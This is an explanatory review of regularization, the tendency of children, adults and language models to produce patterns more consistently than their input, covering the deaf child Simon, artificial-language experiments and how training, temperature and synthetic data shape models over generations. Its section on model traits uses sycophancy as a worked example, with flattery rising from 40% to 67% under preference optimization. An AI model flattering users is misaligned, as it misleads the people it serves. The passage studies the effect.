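# Regularization beyond the input: how human learners and AI models make patterns more consistent than their training data, and what happens over generations

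## What it means to learn a pattern as more regular than it is

Regularization is a learner's tendency to produce a pattern more consistently than it appeared in the examples the learner was given. (Machine-learning engineers use the same word for something unrelated, a penalty that keeps a model simple.) Linguists and psychologists have studied it mostly in people learning languages, where it may explain how a consistent grammar can develop from inconsistent speech. Researchers now also study it in AI language models, which learn from text and increasingly from text that other models wrote.

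The best-known human case is a deaf boy known as Simon. His parents, also deaf, had both learned American Sign Language (ASL) after the age of 15, and they were his only source of it. In *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport (2004) tested him at age seven on the meaningful parts of ASL verbs, such as movements and handshapes, and compared him with his parents and with eight children of native signers. The parents, like other late learners, used the required parts only some of the time, and nothing in the context explained when. Simon used most of them about as regularly as the native signers' children did. According to Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), who reworked the data in a mathematical paper, his parents scored between 65% and 75% correct on parts expressed by motion and location, and Simon scored about 20 points higher.

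Simon adopted his parents' most frequent handshape for vehicles, which was wrong by the standards of ASL. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, treat this error as the most compelling sign that he was working from his parents' signing alone and had not picked up proper ASL from someone else. They describe his use of the handshape as consistent, but Mandelshtam and Komarova report that he used it 73% of the time, compared with 67% for his father and 47% for his mother.

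Mandelshtam and Komarova also showed that a simple learner can produce such an effect. Their learner has a counter that runs from 0 to L. The counter goes up a step each time the learner meets form 1, goes down a step each time it meets form 2, and stops at the ends. The learner then uses form 1 with a probability equal to the counter's position divided by L. If the source uses form 1 more than half the time, the counter spends most of its time near the top, and the learner uses form 1 more often than the source did. They proved this for every L above 1. With the parents' average of 57% and L = 9, their formula gives 73%, which is Simon's figure, but a match to one number is weak evidence when L can be adjusted to fit. The two-form version also fails on the sign for "plane", which the parents got right 28% of the time on average and Simon 67%. A learner of this kind can boost a form that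 rare only if there are several wrong forms and each is rarer still. Mandelshtam and Komarova say that their learner has no explicit innate bias, which is fair as far as grammar goes, but the counting rule itself favours consistency.

Simon's case is also relevant to creoles, the languages that form when people with no common language have to communicate. Most of a creole's earliest speakers are adults who learned it late, so its early grammar should be as inconsistent as that of Simon's parents. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, cite early Hawaiian Creole English. Most speakers usually put the verb between subject and object, but Japanese speakers sometimes put it last and Filipino speakers sometimes put it first. A listener who knew the speaker's background could guess which other word order the speaker might use, but not when. Later creoles have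 lost this inconsistency. The linguist Derek Bickerton had proposed that children supply the missing grammar from innate knowledge. Simon's case suggested that children may only need to make the grammar they hear more consistent.

How far this explains real creoles is disputed, so creoles are weak evidence for regularization, though still a good reason to study it. Many specialists mainly credit adults with creating creole grammar. Blasi, Michaelis and Haspelmath (2017), in *Grammars are robustly transmitted even during the emergence of creole languages*, compared 48 creoles with 111 other languages and concluded that ancestry and contact account for what creoles share. They doubt that creoles pass through a rudimentary stage. A later analysis by Sandro Sessarego, described in the University of Texas at Austin's *How Creole Languages Evolve May Depend on How People Began Using Them* (2020),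 rejects both the view that creoles keep all the grammatical features of their source languages and the view that they have the world's simplest grammars.

### Variants, matching and maximizing

A variant is one of several competing forms or behaviours that can fill the same place, such as two words for one object. Most variation in language depends on context. English speakers say "-in" for "-ing" more often in fast or casual speech. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) describes how people in Glasgow replace the "t" at the end of "cat" with a catch in the throat more or less often depending on their age, their class, how formally they are speaking and the sound that follows. Unpredictable variation is switching between variants that nothing in the context explains. It is rare or absent in established languages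 and common among late learners.

A learner faced with unpredictable variation can copy the proportions or favour the more common variant. Psychologists developed the vocabulary for this in the 1950s with a guessing game. Two lights flash one at a time in random order, light A 70% of the time and light B 30%. Before each flash, the participant guesses which it will be. Many adults drift towards guessing A about 70% of the time, which is called probability matching. Because the guess and the flash are independent, a matcher is right about A on 0.7 × 0.7 of the trials and about B on 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% in total. Someone who always guesses A, a strategy called maximizing, is right 70% of the time. Over-matching falls between the two. For example, a participant who guesses A on 85% of trials is right on 64% of them.

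Whether people match probabilities depends a good deal on the task, although textbooks treated matching as the normal human response for decades. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) paid adults for each correct guess over 240 trials, using shapes on a screen instead of lights. With two options at 70/30, five of 20 participants were maximizing by the last block, six were over-matching, and the other nine were matching or guessing at random. With three options at 70/15/15, twelve of 20 were maximizing and only one was matching. A new experiment with twice as many trials gave similar results. Guinea baboons playing for food maximized with both two and three options. The researchers attribute human matching to a search for a pattern in the sequence, which people give up when a third option makes it too laborious.

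The game differs from language learning because each flash makes a guess right or wrong, so maximizing gets the most guesses right. A child learning to talk isn't scored this way, and if the aim is to speak as the parents do, matching is more faithful. Lopsided output also doesn't prove that the learner remembers the input as lopsided. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, a tutorial review, describes a decision-maker who first arrives at probabilities and then follows a separate policy for choosing, either taking the likeliest option every time or choosing each option in proportion to its probability. A learner could therefore know that a word turned up 70% of the time and still always use it.

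### Putting a number on variety

To compare learners, researchers need a measure of how varied an output is, and the usual one is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each variant, the sum runs over all the variants, and the result is in bits. Two variants used equally often give 1 bit, the maximum for two variants, and a single variant used every time gives 0. A 60/40 pattern has 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971 bits, so it is almost as varied as a 50/50 pattern. A 90/10 pattern has 0.469 bits, so a learner who hears 60/40 and produces 90/10 has removed about half of the variation.

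*The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) defines regularization as a reduction in entropy. This definition also covers cases where every variant survives but each is used only in certain contexts. Suppose a language has four articles, used 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of the time whatever the noun. The entropy is 1.97 bits. Now suppose a learner uses the first two articles only with one class of nouns, which makes up 60% of all nouns, and the other two only with the rest. The overall shares of the four articles stay the same, but once a listener knows the noun's class, only two articles are possible, each equally likely. The remaining uncertainty, called the conditional entropy, is 1 bit, so the learner has regularized 49% of the variation.

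### Less variety, or a different average

Entropy is the same for a 90/10 split as for a 10/90 split, so a fall in entropy doesn't show which variant became dominant. A habit that appears 60% of the time can become perfectly regular by rising to 100% or falling to 0%. Simon's signing, for example, became more consistent, but on the vehicle sign it also moved further from standard ASL.

If ten learners all see a 60/40 pattern, and six end up using only the first variant while four use only the second, each learner's entropy drops to zero. The group still uses the first variant 60% of the time on average, so its pooled output has the same 0.971 bits of entropy as the input. The average can also change while entropy stays the same, as when a group goes from using a variant 40% of the time to using it 60% of the time.

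This matters most for traits, the measurable dispositions of a model that AI researchers tend to worry about, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or pessimism. Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of its answers and its successor does so in 50%. The trait has been amplified fivefold, but the successor's behaviour is more varied, with an entropy of 1 bit against 0.469. An experiment that finds falling variety therefore hasn't shown that any particular trait grows, nor does a growing trait prove regularization. Studies of both kinds go by similar names, so readers easily confuse them.

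### How language models learn, and how one model's text reaches the next

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the main phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the weights so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities.

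The light game rewards maximizing, but training to predict text pushes a model towards probability matching. For each token, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that appeared. Suppose that in some context the text continues with A 70% of the time and B 30%, unpredictably. If the model gives A a probability of q and B the rest, its average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is exactly 0.7. A model that gave A a probability of 1 would incur an infinite penalty the first time B appeared. Real models match these probabilities only approximately, but the scoring rule itself doesn't favour making a pattern more regular than it is.

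Generating text is a separate step from learning the probabilities. Software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Most systems let the user set a temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, a 60/40 choice becomes 69/31, and as the temperature approaches zero, the system picks the most likely token every time, which is maximizing. Raising the probability of likely outputs at the expense of unlikely ones is called sharpening. A model can therefore learn the proportions accurately and still produce text that is more regular than its training data, because someone set the temperature below 1 after training.

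Developers then train the model further, in a step called fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction rule on a smaller set of examples that the developers want the model to imitate. In preference optimization, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is one widely used method. In the standard theory, the ideal result multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows with how much the judges like it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model gives a flattering answer 40% of the time and a blunt one 60%, and the factor for the flattering answer is three times as large, flattery rises to 67%. Lowering the temperature could not have done this, because between two variants it only favors the one that is already more likely. Preference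 optimization can move an average in either direction, whether variety rises or falls.

A new AI model may learn partly from older models, much as Simon learned from his parents. Developers often create synthetic data by having an existing model write answers, worked solutions or whole documents. They usually discard the bad ones and train a new model on the rest. Models also serve as judges in preference optimization, so one model's preferences shape another's answers even when the second isn't trained on any text the first wrote. People also post model-written text on the web, where developers collect it along with other text.

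### When a small tilt becomes a large one

When each generation learns from the one before, the size of the change in a single generation is a poor guide to the eventual outcome. Smith and colleagues found that, in people, weak biases can have strong effects on a language as they accumulate over repeated transmission. They also found that strong biases can have weak effects or none, because mixing the output of many speakers can hide each speaker's effect on the language.

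An idealized calculation shows how much the outcome over generations can depend on what each model learns from. If a model learns a 60/40 pattern perfectly and writes text at a temperature of 0.9, its output will be about 61/39, a difference that few experiments would detect. If each later model learns its predecessor's output perfectly and writes at the same temperature, the tenth model produces the more common variant 76% of the time and the twentieth 97%. If each later model instead learns from an even mixture of its predecessor's output and the original 60/40 text, the temperature still tilts each generation's output in the same way, but the more common variant's share settles at about 62%.

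## Experiments on children and adults learning inconsistent languages

Simon was one child, and nobody controlled what he saw. To find out when learners regularize, researchers need to control the amount of inconsistency and give many people the same input, and artificial languages let them do both. The researcher invents a small vocabulary and a simple grammar, makes one feature unpredictable, and teaches the language by example over several days. Learners then describe scenes they haven't seen before, and the researcher compares their sentences with the ones they heard. Two experiments that Hudson Kam and Newport published in 2005 set the pattern for most later work.

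### Adults who copied the variation

In the first experiment, 40 students at the University of Rochester learned a language of 51 words with verb-subject-object word order. A noun could have a determiner after it, a short word similar to "the" or "a". Which of the two determiners a noun could take depended on its class. The classes were arbitrary for half of the participants, while for the other half, one class contained nouns for countable things and the other contained nouns for substances.

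The researchers asked participants to imagine being shipwrecked on an island where they had to learn the local language. Over six sessions of just under half an hour each, participants watched short videos, heard a sentence describing each one and repeated it aloud, without being given any explanation of the grammar.

Everything in the language was regular except whether a determiner appeared. Depending on the group, 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of nouns had one. Hudson Kam and Newport chose at random which nouns would lack a determiner and kept the rate the same across sessions and for subjects and objects, so there was no rule to discover. In the main test, participants watched a new scene, heard the verb and finished the sentence. Each person had 36 opportunities to use a determiner.

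On average, every group used determiners about as often as it had heard them, and the meaning of the noun classes made no difference. Because averages can hide individual patterns, Hudson Kam and Newport also examined each participant separately, counting a person as systematic if they followed a single pattern with at most one exception. Of the 27 people who heard inconsistent input and knew enough words to take the test, 23 were not systematic, three never used determiners, and one always did. Participants also rated sentences by pointing to happier or sadder faces. Those who had heard more nouns without determiners gave higher ratings to sentences that lacked them.

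The adults departed from the input in one way, using determiners more often the second time they mentioned a noun than the first, though nothing in the input suggested this. In the group that heard the fewest determiners, the gap was about 21 percentage points. Hudson Kam and Newport had looked for the effect because English speakers tend to introduce a thing with "a" and then switch to "the". So even adults who seem to be matching probabilities can make a pattern slightly more predictable than it was in the input.

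### Children and a smaller language

For the second experiment, Hudson Kam and Newport cut the language down to 17 words, with only one determiner, so that young children could manage it. An experimenter taught "Sillyspeak" in person with toys, usually to two or three learners at a time. She drilled the vocabulary but not the grammar, and she told the children she was learning the language along with them, which let her avoid answering their questions about it. Nineteen children started and 15 learned enough to finish. Their average age was about six years and four months. Eight adults went through the same procedure. Eight children and four adults heard the determiner after every noun in the sentences, and the other seven children and four adults heard it after 60% of the nouns.

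Children and adults didn't differ significantly in their average use of determiners, but individual children were more consistent than the averages indicate. In the 60% group, five of the seven children were systematic, with only one always using the determiner and four never using it. Of the four adults in that group, two never used it and two varied.

These numbers are too small to establish a difference between children and adults, and the difference within this experiment was not statistically significant. Hudson Kam and Newport found a significant difference (p < 0.002) when they compared the children with the adults from the first experiment who had heard determiners 60% or 100% of the time. But those adults had learned a language three times as large, from videotapes and without vocabulary drills, so the groups differed in more than age. Hudson Kam and Newport included the eight new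 adults to check that the simpler procedure didn't change how adults behave, but four people per group are too few to confirm this.

It is also unclear whether children who never used the determiner were regularizing. Two of the eight children in the 100% group never used it either, and their sentences had no variation to regularize. They may not have learned the word. Another possible explanation is the vocabulary drills, in which the experimenter said every noun on its own. According to a footnote in the paper, the 60% group heard the determiner with only 35% of nouns when drills and sentences are counted together. On that count the bare noun was the more common variant, and the four children who always left the determiner out had settled on the majority form. The same calculation gives about 58% for the 100% group. All four adults in that group used the determiner every time, so they evidently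 kept the drills and the sentences apart, but it is unknown whether the children did.

Children in the 60% group rated sentences with a determiner an average of 3.5 out of 4 and sentences without one 2.5. They also gave 2.5 to sentences with the determiner before the noun, an order they had never heard. Adults in the same group rated sentences without a determiner 3.1 and those with the wrong order 1.5. Hudson Kam and Newport took this as a sign that children see the language more categorically. That may be right, but most of these children never produced a determiner themselves, even though they rated sentences with one highest.

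### More competing forms

The simplest kind of unpredictable variation is a word that is sometimes present and sometimes absent. Simon's parents varied in a messier way. They used one form most of the time, usually the correct one, and occasionally replaced it with any of several wrong ones. Hudson Kam and Newport called this pattern scattered inconsistency and studied it in a second paper in 2009. They expected it to have the same effect as adding a third light to the guessing game, which makes adults favour the most common option more strongly.

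They taught the 51-word language to 60 adults in five groups of 12. Every group heard the main determiner for a noun's class 60% of the time. The groups differed in what filled the remaining 40%, and the more forms shared it, the more varied the input became:

| What filled the other 40% | Share of each | Entropy of the input |
|---|---|---|
| No determiner | 40% | 0.97 bits |
| 2 other determiners | 20% | 1.37 bits |
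| 4 other determiners | 10% | 1.77 bits |
| 8 other determiners | 5% | 2.17 bits |
| 16 other determiners | 2.5% | 2.57 bits |

Adults who heard the determiner only some of the time roughly reproduced their input, as in the 2005 study. Those who heard two rare forms used the main determiner slightly more than 60% of the time. Its share rose with the number of rare forms, reaching almost 90% with 16. The entropy of that output is about 0.9 bits at most, so these adults removed roughly two thirds of the variation in their input.

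The participants did little to regularize the rare determiners. When they weren't using the main determiner, many people kept to one or two favourite rare forms, but the favourites differed from person to person. Some blended existing determiners into new ones. The participants did remember the rare forms, since they rated sentences containing them well above sentences of a kind they had never heard. The gap in ratings between main and rare determiners widened as the number of rare forms grew, in line with what people produced.

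To test whether the adults were just unable to learn words that came up only 2.5% of the time, Hudson Kam and Newport taught 11 other adults a language with the same 18 determiners at almost the same frequencies, but with one fixed determiner for each noun. Two determiners covered 20 nouns between them, and each of the other 16 went with a single noun. The noun always predicted the determiner, so the conditional entropy was zero.

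These adults made errors on 16% of noun phrases, and their errors didn't favour the common determiners. By a comparable measure, the people who had heard 16 unpredictable forms departed from their input on 44%. Adults can evidently learn a determiner from a few examples if something in the context predicts it. They overuse the main form when its competitors are both rare and unpredictable.

According to Hudson Kam and Newport, this requirement makes it unlikely that adults regularized early creoles. They give the example of Tok Pisin, a contact language of Papua New Guinea that once had five competing ways to mark an action as ongoing. Adults in the experiment who heard roughly five forms used the main one only slightly more often than they had heard it.

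### Children and scattered variation

The third experiment of 2009 used Sillyspeak again, with 30 children, whose average age was almost six, and 16 adults. It kept the 100% and 60% groups and added groups that heard the main determiner 60% of the time and either two or four other determiners the rest of the time. The table shows how many learners followed each pattern.

| Learners and input | Always the main form | Never a determiner | Some other rule | No rule |
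|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 100% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Children, 60%, otherwise none | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Children, 60% and 2 others | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Children, 60% and 4 others | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Adults, 100% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adults, 60%, otherwise none | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Adults, 60% and 2 others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Adults, 60% and 4 others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The counts for the 100% and 60% groups are the same as in 2005 in every category, so these are probably the same people and not a replication. The new evidence comes from the groups that heard scattered variation, and it is much stronger than the old. Fourteen of the 15 children were systematic and none of the eight adults were. If age made no difference, a split that lopsided would come up about twice in 100,000 tries. (This treats each child as an independent case, which isn't quite true of children who learned in small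 groups.)

Children could be systematic without always using the main determiner. Of the 22 children who heard inconsistent input, eight always used the main determiner, eight never used any determiner, three followed some other rule and three followed none. As in the 2005 study, children and adults didn't differ significantly in their average use of the main determiner, so comparing averages alone would have missed the effect.

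A few children made up rules. One used determiners only after objects. Two used them only in sentences that had an object, and one of those two used the form "me", apparently a blend of "meg" and "te", two of the rare determiners. Five of the 60 adults in the first 2009 experiment also made up rules, but theirs always tied particular determiners to particular nouns.

### Simpler languages and older children

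Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2021), in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, tried to remove some of these ambiguities. In their languages a determiner always followed the noun, and only the choice of determiner varied, usually between "ka" and "po". A child who left it out had therefore made an error, which couldn't be mistaken for regularization. They also reduced the vocabulary to six nouns and eight verbs, and taught it with computer games and videos of puppets over five sessions.

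In their first experiment, nine adults and 15 children aged five and six heard one determiner 67% of the time and another 33% of the time, and nothing predicted which one would appear. Adults used the main determiner 67% of the time and children 86%. On the last day, 11 of the 15 children used it every time or all but once. Converted to bits, the average entropy of a child's output that day was 0.29, compared with 0.84 for an adult's and 0.91 for the input. This result is much clearer than the 2005 one because most of the children regularized in the same direction.

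Another 13 children and eight adults learned a version with the same overall frequencies, but four nouns always took the more common determiner and two always took the other. The children used the more common determiner 67% of the time, matching the input. By the last day, they chose the right determiner about 86% of the time for the four nouns and 81% for the other two. Children can learn a minority form when the noun predicts it, as the adults in the 2009 study did with 16 rare forms.

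Austin and colleagues then also tested children aged seven and eight, and made the main determiner less common. The table shows how often each age group used that determiner.

| Main form in the input | Its competitors | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | One at 33% | 86% | not tested | 67% |
| 60% | One at 40% | 73% | 60% | 63% |
| 40% | One at 20%, ten at 4% each | 81% | 49% | 45% |

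The 60/40 language gave the weakest result. The 14 younger children used the main form significantly more than they had heard it, but the difference between them and the adults was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). Six of the 14 followed a strict rule. When the main form made up 40% of the input, the 11 younger children used it 81% of the time on average, twice as often as they had heard it. Only four of them used it with complete or near-complete consistency on the last day, and the group's use of it fell somewhat over the three days of testing, so the high average doesn't mean that most of them had adopted a fixed rule.

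The last two languages show that young children respond to whether a form is the most common option. A determiner that made up 40% of the input accounted for about 27% of the younger children's output when its competitor made up 60%, and for 81% when every competitor was rarer. A form can therefore dominate children's output without being a majority of the input, which fits the cases of deaf children who acquired consistent signs from parents who signed very inconsistently. Austin and colleagues mention a girl called Sarah, whose hearing mother produced the required motion parts of ASL verbs only about 15% of the time. At age ten, Sarah produced them 76% of the time.

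Seven- and eight-year-olds behaved almost like adults. When the main form made up 40% of their input, they used it 49% of the time, significantly more than they had heard it but far less than the younger children used it. The samples were again small, with nine older children and eight adults learning that language, so the age at which the tendency fades is uncertain.

The adults' result in the same row is harder to reconcile with the 2009 study. These adults heard 11 competing forms and used the main form only 45% of the time, whereas the adults who heard 16 competing forms in 2009 raised their use of the main form from 60% to almost 90%. The number of competing forms is evidently not enough to predict what adults will do. Austin and colleagues point to two differences from the earlier study, which are that their main form was less common in the input and that it had a clear runner-up at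 20%.

Young children do not always regularize strongly. In *Acquiring variation in an artificial language*, Samara, Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Elizabeth Wonnacott in which six-year-olds learned a partly artificial language with two competing particles, one more common than the other. The children regularized measurably, but generally not to the point of always using one form.

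### Variation that children learn to copy

Young children don't regularize everything they hear, or the variation in ordinary speech would disappear within a generation. English speakers often drop the final "t" or "d" in words such as "west" and "sand", more in some contexts than in others, and children learn to do the same. The sociolinguist William Labov recorded three children in Philadelphia, aged six, seven and nine, talking with their families. According to Chen and Schuler, in *Adults regularize variation when linguistic cues suggest low input reliability*, the seven-year-old followed the same constraints as his parents, dropping these sounds more before certain consonants than before vowels and more in casual conversation. Samara and colleagues describe the same recordings more cautiously, saying that the six- and seven-year-olds had picked up some of the adult patterns, such as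 hardly ever dropping the sound before a pause, but not others.

Later work that Samara and colleagues review found some of these patterns in even younger children. Sixteen three- and four-year-olds in Philadelphia had learned several of the ways grammar and neighbouring sounds affect whether speakers drop "t" and "d", but they didn't yet adjust for formality. Scottish two- and three-year-olds varied their pronunciation with neighbouring sounds as their caregivers did, but didn't match their caregivers' shifts in style.

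Natural speech is limited as evidence because a child can seem sensitive to social rules without knowing any. In some communities, girls use standard pronunciations more than boys, just as women use them more than men. But one study found that parents use more standard pronunciations when they talk to girls than when they talk to boys. A girl could therefore be matching the proportions she hears, which would count against regularization but wouldn't show that she knows women and men talk differently.

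Samara and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the input. They taught six-year-olds and adults a partly artificial language, spoken by a man and a woman, in which one of two meaningless particles followed every noun. In one version, the man always used one particle and the woman always used the other. In another, the speaker affected only how likely each particle was, and in a third, the speaker made no difference. In the first two versions, both children and adults learned the connection between speaker and particle. Adults learned it better than children, and both groups learned it better when it had no exceptions.

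Children and adults also regularized in all three versions, but in different ways. Children used one particle more and the other less, while adults paired particles with particular nouns. The same learner can therefore learn what governs a variation and regularize it at the same time. Similarly, in a 2015 experiment by Hudson Kam, which Austin and colleagues summarize, children heard a determiner either after 75% of subjects and 25% of objects, or after 60% of all nouns with nothing to predict it. They regularized in both cases, but significantly less when the noun's role in the sentence affected how likely the determiner was.

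Chen and Schuler argue that predictability does not fully explain which variation learners copy and which they regularize. Children sometimes regularize variation that is partly predictable, as in the experiments just described, and children in a study in a natural setting learned variation that nothing seemed to predict. Adults usually match both kinds. Chen and Schuler suggest that learners also respond to signs that the input is unreliable. Simon's parents, for instance, made unusual errors and signed less fluently than native signers, so he might have inferred that not everything they signed was worth copying.

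A written experiment with 134 participants, all adults, tested whether people regularize more when they have reason to think the variation comes from mistakes. Participants learned a language in which one plural marker, such as "ka", appeared on 60% of plurals and four others appeared on 10% each. For some participants, the rare markers were clearly different syllables, such as "po" and "su". For others, they looked like typing errors, such as "kq" and "kka". The researchers told some participants that the sentences came from an experimenter, and others that they came from an earlier participant who had worked under time pressure and might have made mistakes. Participants regularized more only when the rare markers looked like typos and they had been told that the sentences came from the earlier participant.

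In a spoken version with 79 other adults, rare markers that sounded like mispronunciations, such as "ga" for "ka", increased regularization whether or not the researchers described the speaker as native. People who heard these markers on 40% of plurals produced them on only 12% of test trials if they believed the speaker was native and 17% if they didn't. This result supports the idea less strongly than it seems to, because participants may have misheard "ga" as "ka" and faithfully copied what they thought they heard. Chen and Schuler acknowledge that their design can't rule this out. The written result is harder to explain as misreading, because the same typo-like markers had an effect there only in combination with the story.

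In *Age Effects in the Acquisition of Phonological Variation*, Sneller and Newport varied both the learners' age and the structure of the variation, using artificial languages in which words had more than one pronunciation. When the grammar made one pronunciation more likely than another, the youngest children mostly used the basic form of the word, while adults matched the proportions. Older children learned which contexts favoured which pronunciation but didn't reproduce the rates. Children may therefore regularize a pattern first and learn its finer conditions years later, which would explain how dialects keep their variation even though every speaker starts out as a young child. How much people regularize depends on their age and on the structure of the variation, including how many variants compete, how common the leading one is and whether anything predicts the choice.

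## Experiments on why learners regularize

Young children regularize more than adults, and researchers have proposed several explanations, more than one of which may be true. Children remember less than adults, take longer to find words and have less experience of how languages work. Any of these could matter, so comparing children with adults isn't enough to identify the cause.

Elissa Newport's "less is more" hypothesis attributes regularization to children's limited memory. A child who fails to store or recall rare and inconsistent forms ends up with a simpler language than the one she heard. A related explanation is that the child stores all the forms, but the most accessible one comes to mind first when she speaks, and saying it makes it more accessible still. Other researchers suspect that learners prefer simple systems in every kind of learning, or that they have an expectation of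 consistency specific to language. Learners may also assume that speakers have reasons for their choices, and ignore variation that looks like error.

These explanations differ on whether regularity arises in learning or in production. A person who hears a 60/40 pattern and produces 90/10 may have misremembered it, or may remember it correctly but still use the common form more often. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to ask people what they remember, or disrupt learning and speaking separately.

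The same ambiguity arises outside language. One study found that people with poorer short-term memory were better at detecting a correlation, supposedly because they relied on small samples, which tend to exaggerate correlations. In *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations*, Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2006) considered whether these people just make simpler predictions, without perceiving the correlation as any stronger.

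### Distracting people while they learn

If children regularize because their memory is poor, adults should regularize more when they have something else to remember. Perfors (2011), in *Memory limitations alone do not lead to over-regularization*, tested this with a language of ten nouns. A main determiner followed each noun 60% of the time, and four others followed it 10% of the time each. On each of 200 trials, adults saw a picture and heard a label for it. Fifty of them also memorized three or six letters on every trial and reported them after seeing the picture. Perfors compared them with 25 people from an earlier study who had no letters to remember.

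Memorizing letters clearly interfered with learning. People without letters to memorize got 67% of the nouns right, compared with 47% for those memorizing three letters and 41% for those memorizing six. But the distracted groups didn't use the main determiner significantly more often, and few people in any group were consistent. Only 57 people learned enough nouns for the main comparison, so it could have missed a small effect. However, the result held up in seven later experiments reported in *When do memory limitations lead to regularization?* (Perfors, 2012), where load during learning didn't increase regularization in adults.

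Perfors also built a computer model that suggests why forgetting alone isn't enough to cause regularization. Suppose a learner hears ten determiners, six of which are the main one and four of which are different rare ones, and then forgets six of the ten at random. On average, the four that remain have the same proportions as the original ten, because each determiner is forgotten in proportion to how often it was heard. In the model, learners regularized only if they had lost a lot of data and also expected consistency from the start. The expectation had little effect when data were plentiful, since hearing a form 600 times in 1,000 is far better evidence of a true 60% rate than hearing it three times in five.

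Forgetting could still regularize a language if people selectively forgot rare forms. These experiments also don't rule out "less is more" for children, because a distracted adult still has an adult's expectations about language. But they are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which less memory during learning is enough to cause regularization.

### The same task with marbles and with words

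If a general limit on memory or attention causes regularization, people should also regularize things that have nothing to do with language. An earlier experiment by Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths found that people reduced variation when they learned names for objects and increased it when they learned about coin flips. But participants had to learn about six objects and only one coin, so the naming task was also harder.

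Ferdinand and colleagues varied the material and the difficulty separately in an online experiment with 512 adults. Some participants watched marbles of two colours being drawn from a container, while others saw an object named with two nonsense words. After ten draws or namings, in a ratio between 5:5 and 10:0, they produced ten of their own by clicking on the options. The easy version had one container or object, and the hard version had six, shown in mixed order and each with a different ratio. Participants got no feedback and did not have to predict the next draw, so maximizing brought no reward.

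| Task | Participants | Average loss of entropy | Share of variation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles, one container | 192 | 0.01 bits | Not significant |
| Marbles, six containers | 64 | 0.17 bits | 26% |
| Words, one object | 192 | 0.19 bits | 28% |
| Words, six objects | 64 | 0.36 bits | 53% |

Going from one set to six increased the share of variation lost by about 25 percentage points, for both marbles and words. Going from marbles to words increased it by about 27 points, whether there was one set or six. The two effects add up to 52 points, almost exactly the loss in the group that had both six sets and words. The effect of the number of sets did not detectably differ between marbles and words (p = 0.94). Ferdinand and colleagues therefore concluded that regularization has at least two independent sources, one general and one triggered by linguistic material.

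Individual results also showed the difference. Six of the 64 people with six marble sets gave completely regular output for every set, compared with 22 of the 64 people with six word sets. Nineteen of the people with marbles produced significantly more variety than probability matching would produce, compared with eight of those with words.

In 150 of the 570 cases where output was more regular than input, the participant had overused the rarer variant instead of the more common one. This was more likely when the rarer variant had appeared early in the sequence. In the six-word group, overuse of the rarer word offset overuse of the more common one, so the average use of the more common word didn't change significantly, even though more than half of the variation had disappeared.

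Afterwards, participants used a slider to estimate the underlying proportions of what they had seen. Their estimates were not more regular than the input in any of the four conditions, though they were noisier with six sets. What participants had produced was more regular than their own estimates in every condition, which points to production as the main source of regularization. Ferdinand and colleagues caution that the slider may tap explicit knowledge while the clicking draws on something less conscious.

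The 25 points for load and the 27 for language also have more than one possible interpretation. The six-set tasks took about 11 and a half minutes and the others under four, so participants' attention may have flagged. The marble task may have been partly linguistic, since people could have said the colours to themselves. The effect of words may reflect people's ideas about communication rather than a mechanism specific to language. According to Ferdinand and colleagues, other experiments have found that people regularize more when they use an artificial language with a partner, and even when they only believe they have one.

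### Children who knew both forms but said one

Better evidence about production in children comes from Schwab, Lew-Williams and Goldberg (2018), in *When regularization gets it wrong*. They taught six-year-olds to describe puppets the way "Mr. Chicken" did, with "po" or "dax" before each noun. One word went with three male puppets and the other with three female ones, and each also went with either a book or a ball. One set of puppets appeared twice as often, so children heard one word 67% of the time. The variation was predictable, and adults learned it almost perfectly. The children didn't notice the connection with gender, although a separate group of six-year-olds could easily tell which puppets were male and female.

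When 20 children had to describe the puppets themselves, 17 used one word on more than 69% of trials, which is more than chance would explain if they used both words equally. Of those 17, seven always used the more common word, four strongly favoured it, and six favoured the less common one. The experimenter had made the children practise both words just before the test, so they hadn't forgotten that there were two.

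Another 20 children had the same training, but the experimenter then said two versions of each sentence and asked which one Mr. Chicken would say. None chose the same word on more than 69% of trials. They were right about familiar puppets 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the children who had to speak. Schwab and colleagues concluded that children oversimplify only in production. Retrieving a word makes it easier to retrieve again, and a child who hasn't yet worked out the system has no reason to switch. They also point out that the children in the 2005 Sillyspeak experiment showed no preference when they chose between two sentences, even though most were consistent when they spoke.

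This is good evidence that children don't reject the second form, but weaker evidence that they learned the pattern accurately, because a child who guesses between two sentences will also choose each word about half the time. The children who chose between sentences did better than chance on familiar puppets, but not on new ones. The two tests involved different children, so the experiment doesn't show that any one child knew more than they said.

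If difficulty with retrieval causes regularization, easier retrieval should reduce it. Smith and colleagues note that children regularize less when researchers mix the new grammatical words with familiar English vocabulary. But familiar vocabulary could help with learning as well as speaking, and it doesn't always prevent regularization. Most of the children in the puppet experiment regularized even though the nouns were English.

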